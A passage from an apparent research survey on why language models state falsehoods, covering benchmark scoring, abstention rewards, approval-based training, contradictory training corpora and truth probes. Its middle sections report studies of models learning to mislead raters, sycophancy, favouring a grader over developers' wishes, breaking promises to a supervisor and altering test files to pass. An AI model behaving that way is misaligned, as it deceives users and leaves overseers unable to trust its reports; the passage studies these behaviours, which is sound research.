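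The meaning of "valid" comes from the assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework has no semantic notion of truth and treats a fact as any statement that the document distribution can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, if it produces statements that Wikipedia lacks. The *Nature* article takes the division into valid texts and errors as given and assumes that the training distribution never produces an error. This assumption fails when a corpus contains both a misconception and its correction. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations in that case, but the theorem does not cover it.

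### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Hallucinations persist after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

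The effect can change which model ranks first. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

An old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose the examiner wants an answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. For an answer with a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected score is

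$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. A guess with 60% confidence then has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so abstaining is better. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of $+0.6$.

| Confidence in the answer | Right-or-wrong grading | $t=0.5$, penalty 1 | $t=0.75$, penalty 3 | $t=0.9$, penalty 9 |
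|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The method also helped the other three models under every penalty tested.

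Abstaining would be pointless when the penalty is zero, so the researchers replaced the method with one that picks the better of the two answers, which makes that comparison less clean. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the stakes led models to abstain more in almost every case, but not nearly enough.

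### Training that pays for abstaining

The open-rubric experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but not the models' weights. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of $t = 0.5$. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When a group contains both a wrong answer and an "I don't know", the two-valued reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer one over the other, while the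 three-valued reward scores the abstention higher.

The table shows how the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model performed on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it had access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward with neutral abstention | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

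The model with the three-valued reward was right on about 74% of the questions it answered, compared with 60% for the model with the right-or-wrong reward. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the first model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the second gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. This suggests that the network had usable information about its own reliability, and that right-or-wrong training had trained it not to use that information.

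Despite this gain, the three-valued reward led to fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward, 44.4% compared with 52.2% averaged over four datasets. The balance between answering and abstaining also depends on the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues set that reward to 0.5, the model abstained on 33.7% of the CRAG questions, and when they set it to −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4%.

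A fixed penalty trains a model for one level of risk. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used the penalty $t/(1-t)$ to train a single model to follow whatever threshold $t$ the user states in the prompt. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model abstained equally often at every threshold.

He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty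 has no effect. It can have an effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

They removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate the training, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. This scaling does not affect whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward. In a model with four billion parameters, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 now increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the user had requested.

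Other recent methods adjust the reward according to the model's confidence or ability. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search agent more for abstaining on questions it is less likely to answer correctly, and reduces this reward to stop it from abstaining on everything. *CalibraRL* (2026) adds a penalty based on the Brier score, so that a confident wrong answer is penalized more than a hesitant one. A wrong answer always loses at least one point, so a model can't avoid the penalty by expressing little confidence.

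All these experiments need a way to mark answers as right or wrong. They show that models can learn when their answers are likely to pass that check, but whether this amounts to knowing when they are right depends on the check.

### Training on human approval

Many questions have no answer key, so developers often rely on people's ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters have little time. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. The reward for story answers came from networks that imitated human judgements. The reward for programs came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the human evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge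 a program.

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. It also made wrong outputs more convincing:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
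| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more persuasive quotations and statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The networks that provided the reward were not given the stories. The model often could not find the right answer, and the reward networks could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model could learn little except how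 to argue persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward, but gave both networks enough of the story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they made the missing text unavailable again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

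They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they retrained models for only one of the three settings. Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers therefore still holds for the models in that study, but it is weak evidence that ordinary human-feedback training has this effect. Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that training on approval improves persuasion when the reward cannot detect correctness, and can improve correctness when the reward does detect it.

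In other settings too, approval can diverge from truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after human-feedback training. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a marketplace benchmark, the training also increased all four measured forms of misleading speech: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to create a false impression.

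Raters may also prefer responses that agree with them. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which a bias in preference data passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

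### Separating the grader from the user

Most of these experiments measure what a model does under a particular reward. They do not show whether it has learned to do the task well or to satisfy whatever grades it, because both usually produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

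They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what the automated grader rewards and what someone else wants, then trained a model further on them. In one version, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model cannot imitate behavior it has read about there.

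Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model's code has a feature $f$ when the documents say that the grader wants it and the other party does not. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the model writes double quotation marks 80% of the time when the grader prefers them and 30% when the users do, the difference is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison has to reverse both preferences because a model that follows users' preferences might otherwise treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users like.

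Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leadership. The training had therefore increased the grader's influence specifically, rather than the model's general sensitivity to instructions.

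Another experiment tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
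|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary test that visibly rewarded honesty could have made the late model look like an improvement. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The method also identified models known to cheat. Redwood Research had trained models that passed programming tests by altering the test files. For one of these, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

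The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, some of which showed only a weak or uncertain increase. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. When tested on models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party. For the model meant to please users, however, it did not favour users over the grader in three of the four tests. The change between early and late o3 is more convincing than any single score, because a flaw in the documents would have affected both stages.

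This is some of the most direct evidence about a model's aim. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader even when it recognises that its developers want something else, but not that reinforcement learning always does so.

### Truth, a checker's verdict and approval

Training can reward truth only through some process that detects it. Even under the scoring rule with a threshold, the expected score depends on $q$, the probability that the grader will mark the answer as correct, rather than the probability that it is true. Suppose that, given a model's evidence, answer A is 90% likely to be true, but a common misconception makes it 80% likely that the answer key lists B. With a threshold of 0.75, B has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = +0.2$. Even if the key lists A in all the remaining cases, A has an expected score of $0.2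 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$. A model that maximises its expected score will therefore answer B, even though A is more likely to be true.

The accuracy of a verdict depends on what the checker examines. A program that checks mathematical proofs examines every step, so its verdict on a formal statement is almost always right, though people must still check that the statement expresses the question they meant to ask. Tests of a program examine only some inputs. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used had 34 tests on average, and a program could earn the training reward by passing two. A verdict also becomes unreliable if the model can alter the checker, as Redwood's models did.

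Raters' approval matches the truth when they have the relevant evidence, enough time to use it and no stronger preference for something else, such as agreement. Raters can reward only what they believe, but better evidence brings their beliefs closer to the facts. Developers can also combine sources of reward, for example by using a checker for mathematics and informed raters for history.

Friedl and colleagues proved that even if a grader is right about every training example, its grades do not determine which aim the model acquires. The aim can matter once the model believes that the grader rewards something else.

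## Training experiments on text that contradicts itself

Pre-training has no grader to reward correct answers. If it favours them anyway, the cause must lie in the text or in how networks learn from it. The bound that Kalai and colleagues proved does not settle whether pre-training favours correct answers, because it assumes text without errors. Several researchers have trained models on text they wrote to contain contradictions, so they knew exactly how often each answer appeared.

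### Comparing the correct answer with every wrong one

Krestnikov used a program to write 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the corpus, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus the mistakes are random. In another, a single false rule produces all the mistakes for a given type of problem.

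One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct answer is 2x + 15, and a random error might give 2x + 11. A consistent false rule might be to multiply only the first term in the brackets, which turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives the answer 2x + 5. The corpus would then repeat this mistake in every problem of the same type.

Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct answers by checking whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This test can mislead, because a model that only copies the frequencies of answers in its training data also passes when the errors are spread over several wrong answers. If half the answers in the data are correct and the rest are split evenly among four wrong ones, such a model gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong one.

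Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones that the program could have written:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

In the example, the share is $0.5/(0.5 + 4 \times 0.125) = 0.5$. It is also 0.5 if the model has memorised the wrong answer in the corpus and gives it the full remaining 0.5. The null value is therefore 50%, the score of a model that reproduces frequencies and has no preference. In the first case, scoring the correct answer against only one of the four wrong ones would give $0.5/0.625$, or 80%.

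### Random errors and consistent ones

The table shows the results for four sizes of model, averaged over four training runs each. With random errors, a problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average.

| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution wins against one error | Random errors: share against all errors | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
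| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors by only 9 points, although the usual comparison makes the advantage look like 37. A second corpus, in which each text solves its problem either correctly or wrongly, gave a similar share of 59.4% at the same size.

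The measure can give smaller models low shares even if they do not favour errors, because they give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, and the sum over all possible errors counts this against the correct answer. Krestnikov estimated the effect using models trained on related problems with only correct solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A small model could therefore have a slight preference for correct solutions that the measure does not show. On the second corpus, the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

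The correct solution had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. The shares were between 46.7% and 49.3% among solutions of equal length. A consistent rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, so the result does not depend on how the model divides its probability among errors.

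The difference also appeared when Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions to new problems. Those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. Part of this gap may arise because the random errors were scattered, rather than from a preference for correct answers.

### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors take more forms than consistent ones, and a model cannot predict which random error will come next. To separate these two properties, Krestnikov varied how wrong answers were chosen for the corpus but always scored the correct answer against the same set of about 17 possible errors.

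In the easiest version, one of ten fixed offsets was added to the correct product of two numbers. The last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, a pattern that a model can learn. In harder versions, the offset depended on the sum of two or three last digits. In another version, it depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the pattern. The table gives the results on new problems for models with 474 million parameters.

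| What determines the error | Share against all possible errors | Share against the one error that the corpus would use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | not applicable |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Three last digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| Two last digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| One last digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

The last column mainly measures how well the model learned to predict the error. A model that copied frequencies without learning the pattern would score above 90% in that column. As the error became more predictable, the correct answer's share against all errors fell from about 55% to 43.4%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with shares of 56.6% for random errors and 43.7% for the most predictable ones.

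The model still favoured the correct answer over the predictable error, by about 65 to 35. Together, the two shares imply that the correct answer received roughly 43% of the probability, that error about 24%, and all the other errors about a third. The model may simply have been less confident in the correct answer. Krestnikov could not test this, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the models no longer exist. The corpora also contained different problems, so some models may have learned the arithmetic better than others.

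### The compression explanation and an exception to it

The first version of the paper explained its results through compression. A model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. One correct rule covers many answers, whereas random errors must each be stored separately. A consistent false rule takes about as many bits to store as the correct one, so compression favours neither. If compression were the whole explanation, the model should give the correct answer more probability when the competing system of errors is more complicated.

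Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In one, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules for each type of problem and chose among them at random. With two false rules instead of one, the correct answer beat a single error 79% of the time, up from 47%. But the correct answer's share against all errors combined barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the same probability among more errors.

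The other experiment used a single false rule and increased the number of constants needed to state it from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share of the probability rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with every error the rule could have produced. Models that had not learned the constants spread their probability over several errors.

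Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system. The paper also no longer claims that the preference exists at every size, or that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance. Compression may still explain why models favor correct answers over random errors but not over most of the consistent ones, but neither experiment measured compression.

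The second experiment also produced an exception with its simplest rule, which always added the same constant to the first product in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. If the constant were 3, 7 × 8 would always be 59. The rule is consistent, yet the correct answer received 55.6% of the probability in the model with 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the one with 3.5 million. Consistency alone therefore does not determine whether a false rule can compete with the correct one. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

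### How often each answer appears

Krestnikov found that models with 3.5 million parameters followed a consistent false rule when it appeared more often than the correct one. The comparison with a single error is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

| Texts that use the false rule | Problems where the false answer is more probable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
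| 80% | 90.4% |

Random errors had less effect. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 20%. Models with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% when all the solutions had the same length.

In these corpora, neither a text's style nor its source indicates which answers are correct. Real documents often contain such clues, and other experiments have tested whether models use them.

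### Formal style and good spelling

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, took pre-trained models and trained them further on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two incompatible sets of details. For example, one birthplace might appear in five biographies written like newspaper articles and another in five written like novels. As Zucchet and colleagues point out, a model cannot derive the details in such biographies from one another, so it can give them only by recalling what it has read.

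The researchers then counted how often the model gave one version a higher probability than the other. This comparison avoids the problem Krestnikov identified, because each detail had exactly two versions that appeared equally often. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of cases and over the social media version in 60.7%. It favoured correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones in 59.5% of cases. It favoured newspapers and scientific reports about equally often.

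These effects were modest and varied with the type of detail. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 80.1% of cases for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. This preference remained when the researchers worded the test statements like a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the question. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

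Li and colleagues suggest that models favour styles whose content usually agrees with other text. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers. For some people, they
 added biographies without a named source, which agreed with one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model then favoured that group even for people who had no added biographies. It learned the same kind of preference when the only clue was whether a publication's volume number was above or below 1,000.

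The model's original preference for formal style, shown by its favouring newspapers over novels, also disappeared when the additional biographies agreed with both sources equally often. When the biographies agreed with novels nine times as often as with newspapers, the model favoured novels. Agreement with other text therefore has a causal effect on the model's preferences during further training, and is a plausible origin of its preference for formality. The researchers did not repeat the test during pre-training because of the cost.

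### Sources that proved reliable

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability changes what a model later learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and used short definitions to link each alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, each representing a different source.

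The experiment had two stages:

1. The model learned from definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. If the definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag always disagreed with the answers.
2. The model learned from definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. Both tags now came with definitions that the researchers counted as correct.

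When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, a model with 2.8 billion parameters answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. Frequency cannot explain it, because each tag introduced the same number of new definitions. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source in the second.

The gap grew as the tags became better indicators of reliability in the first stage, and it disappeared when they carried no information. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it even in the exceptional cases, using definitions from the usually reliable source more than definitions that matched the answers but came from the other source. A small model trained from scratch showed a weaker version of the effect, so the effect does not require pre-training on ordinary text.

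One result does not fit this account. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and they did not find a conclusive mechanism for the main effect. They also note that all their datasets were artificial.

A later study found little sign of such trust in more realistic documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false claims to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, using up to 40,000 generated documents per claim. They varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were well known, invented but believable, or absent, and this made no clear difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced adoption on some tests, but it also made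 the documents more generic. Adoption depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly.

The two results are compatible. Slocum and colleagues gave their model thousands of documents that all supported the same claim, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave theirs very little information about each alias. A source's reputation might matter when evidence is scarce and have no visible effect when thousands of documents agree. Nobody has shown how much reputation matters in pre-training, where reliable and unreliable sources contradict each other directly.

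### Truthful personas

No single author is right about everything, so a model that only tracks individual authors cannot easily separate true statements from false ones in general. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model can do this by grouping authors. If people who are right about vaccines also tend to be right about history, and their texts share features, a model can learn a "truthful persona" that covers them all.

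They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training the Alpaca model on true answers to some of these questions raised its truthful answers to the others from 39.0% to 74.4%, according to an automatic judge. Human judges gave lower scores, but theirs also rose, from 31.7% to 58.0%. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model could not have deduced the new answers from the old ones. Training on ordinary quiz questions produced no such gain.

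Another explanation is that the model learned a habit of answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn a general tendency towards falsehood than towards truth.

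Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations by invented speakers. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one corpus, some speakers used the true meaning of nearly every operator and another speaker nearly always used the false one. In the other corpus, each speaker was right about a different set of operators.

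The researchers then tested speakers who used only three of the four operators in the training corpus. When the corpus included a truthful group, the model predicted that a truthful speaker would use the fourth operator correctly too. Without such a group, its predictions were erratic. It even predicted that the most truthful speaker would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar speaker in the corpus did.

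This shows that a model can extend a speaker's reliability to new topics if speakers who are reliable on one topic in the training text also tend to be reliable on others. But because the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, swapping the two labels would leave the equations unchanged. The model had learned which speakers agree with one another. The corpus, like Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, contained no independent facts that could make one group right.

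### Truth without clues from style

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later removed the named speakers and all differences in style. They trained small transformers on pairs of simple facts, such as a city and its country followed by a person and their nationality. Both facts were correct in a proportion $\rho$ of the examples and random in the rest. The first fact therefore indicated whether the second would be correct.

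Using this clue lowers the prediction loss. If there are very many possible answers, the saving on the second fact approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. It is one bit when half of the examples are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

When only 1% of the examples were incorrect, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, it also developed an internal signal that separated correct first facts from incorrect ones, and it became less confident in the usual answer after an error. When every example was correct, the fully trainable models developed no such signal.

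Llama 3, a pre-trained model with eight billion parameters, showed a similar sensitivity. The probability it assigned to the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This is what one would expect if a model treats a false sentence as a sign that more will follow.

The study supports a central part of the persona idea, since a model can use one statement's accuracy to predict another's without stylistic cues. In these experiments, "true" means the answer that appears most often for a given subject, so a misconception that dominated the corpus would count as true.

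It is less clear how strongly errors cluster in real text. The researchers analysed news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened, and found that events marked as not having happened appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But an article can correctly report that an event did not happen, so the figure is weak evidence of how often false assertions occur together.

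### From controlled text to deployed models

Training from scratch, which Hase and colleagues also used to test editing, lets researchers keep frequency and style equal. Because Krestnikov's corpora are controlled in this way, the results with consistent rules are good evidence that next-token prediction does not favour correct answers merely because they are correct. A few clear cases are enough to refute a general tendency, and these cover models from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

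The preference for correct answers over random errors may not extend to other kinds of facts. In mathematics, correct answers follow rules and random errors do not, so a model may favour correct answers because they are easier to predict. A person's true birthday is as arbitrary as a false one, so if predictability explains the result, a model would have to rely on how often each date appears or on clues about the source.

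Krestnikov also tried to repeat the experiment with Wikipedia text. When half of the paragraphs followed one consistent substitution, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan", the models chose the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so they did not filter out this falsehood either. Random substitutions created too many possible errors to list, which made a fair measurement impossible. Even paragraphs with a single replaced name had about 2,800 alternatives, and a model trained only on the original text gave the correct one only 5.6% of the total. The share measure therefore works only where the possible errors are few enough for researchers to list.

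False claims in real text also have consequences that other documents may contradict. Someone who systematically miscalculates distances will disagree with maps, timetables and travellers' reports. One of Krestnikov's additional experiments suggests that such contradictions affect which answer a model favours. When problems included checks that linked a false rule to other areas of mathematics, the correct answer won 70.9% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4%. These figures come from comparisons with a single error, so they may overstate the effect. Repeating the experiment with the share measure would help show whether training on text with many such links can favour correct answers where training on isolated problems does not.

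Size and architecture may matter too. The preference for correct answers over random errors was clear in 418-million-parameter models with a recent design, but in an older design of nearly the same size it was too small to distinguish from chance. The largest models were far smaller than those that companies deploy, were trained on less than half of their corpus, and had no post-training. A deployed assistant's choice between two conflicting claims may depend on how often each appeared, which sources made it, how well it fits with other text, and which answers graders rewarded. These experiments cannot show how much each factor contributes.

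## Tests of trained models: internal states and behaviour

Researchers can also test a trained model without knowing which texts or rewards shaped it. Some search the network's internal states for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Others ask the model related questions, offer it bets or argue with it, and check whether its answers are consistent. Such tests can show whether a model represents truth and whether its behaviour tracks it, though they may not settle whether the model aims at truth.

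### How researchers train a truth probe

Levinstein and Herrmann describe the usual method. Experimenters write true and false statements and run each one through the language model. At every layer, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The experimenters save the activations for a token at the end of the statement, because earlier tokens cannot reflect the whole sentence. They then fit a small classifier to these numbers. The simplest kind computes

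$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until true statements score high and false ones low. The language model itself does not change.

A good test uses statements on a topic that the probe was not trained on. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on five topics, such as cities and inventions, and tested them on a sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

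Many later studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

A high value shows that something in the activations correlates with truth in the test statements, but it may not be truth itself. "The earth orbits the sun" is true, but it is also commonly written and is the answer a user would expect from an assistant. A control has to separate these properties.

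### Negated sentences

As a control, Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which reverses the statement's truth value but keeps most of the words. The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements, probe trained on other topics without negations | Negated statements, after adding the originals and negations from the other topic |
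|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Most of the probes trained without negations did worse than chance. A probe that had learned which words belong together would make this mistake, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without "doesn't". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that only correlated with truth in the training statements. They also reported basic failures in a method by Burns and colleagues (2022), which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one.

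Bürger and colleagues (2024) later offered a more specific explanation, which *Social Priors* (2026) uses to build a probe. It treats the activations for statement $j$ in set $i$ as

$$a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for the set, $\tau_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p_i$ is $+1$ for affirmative sentences and $-1$ for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true statements in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ does so in affirmative sentences and points the opposite way in negated ones.

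A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns roughly $t_G + t_P$. In negated sentences, however, true and false statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. The probe's score then changes in proportion to

$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2 .$$

If $t_P$ is the longer of the two, this is negative and the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. So a probe can fail on negations even when the network has a general truth direction, provided nothing in the probe's training would isolate that direction.

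The remedy is to train probes on both affirmative and negated statements. *Social Priors* trained a probe on statements about cities, statements about Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. On 200 other statements, the probe's AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. But with a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements, the probe accepted only half of the true ones in the median model.

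Probes could also use wording as a shortcut. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported linear truth directions that carry over to new topics. To test how much wording alone could explain, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on short word sequences from Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. A classifier trained on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", got 49% of the translation statements right. Probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both got 97%, so they had detected something other than wording.

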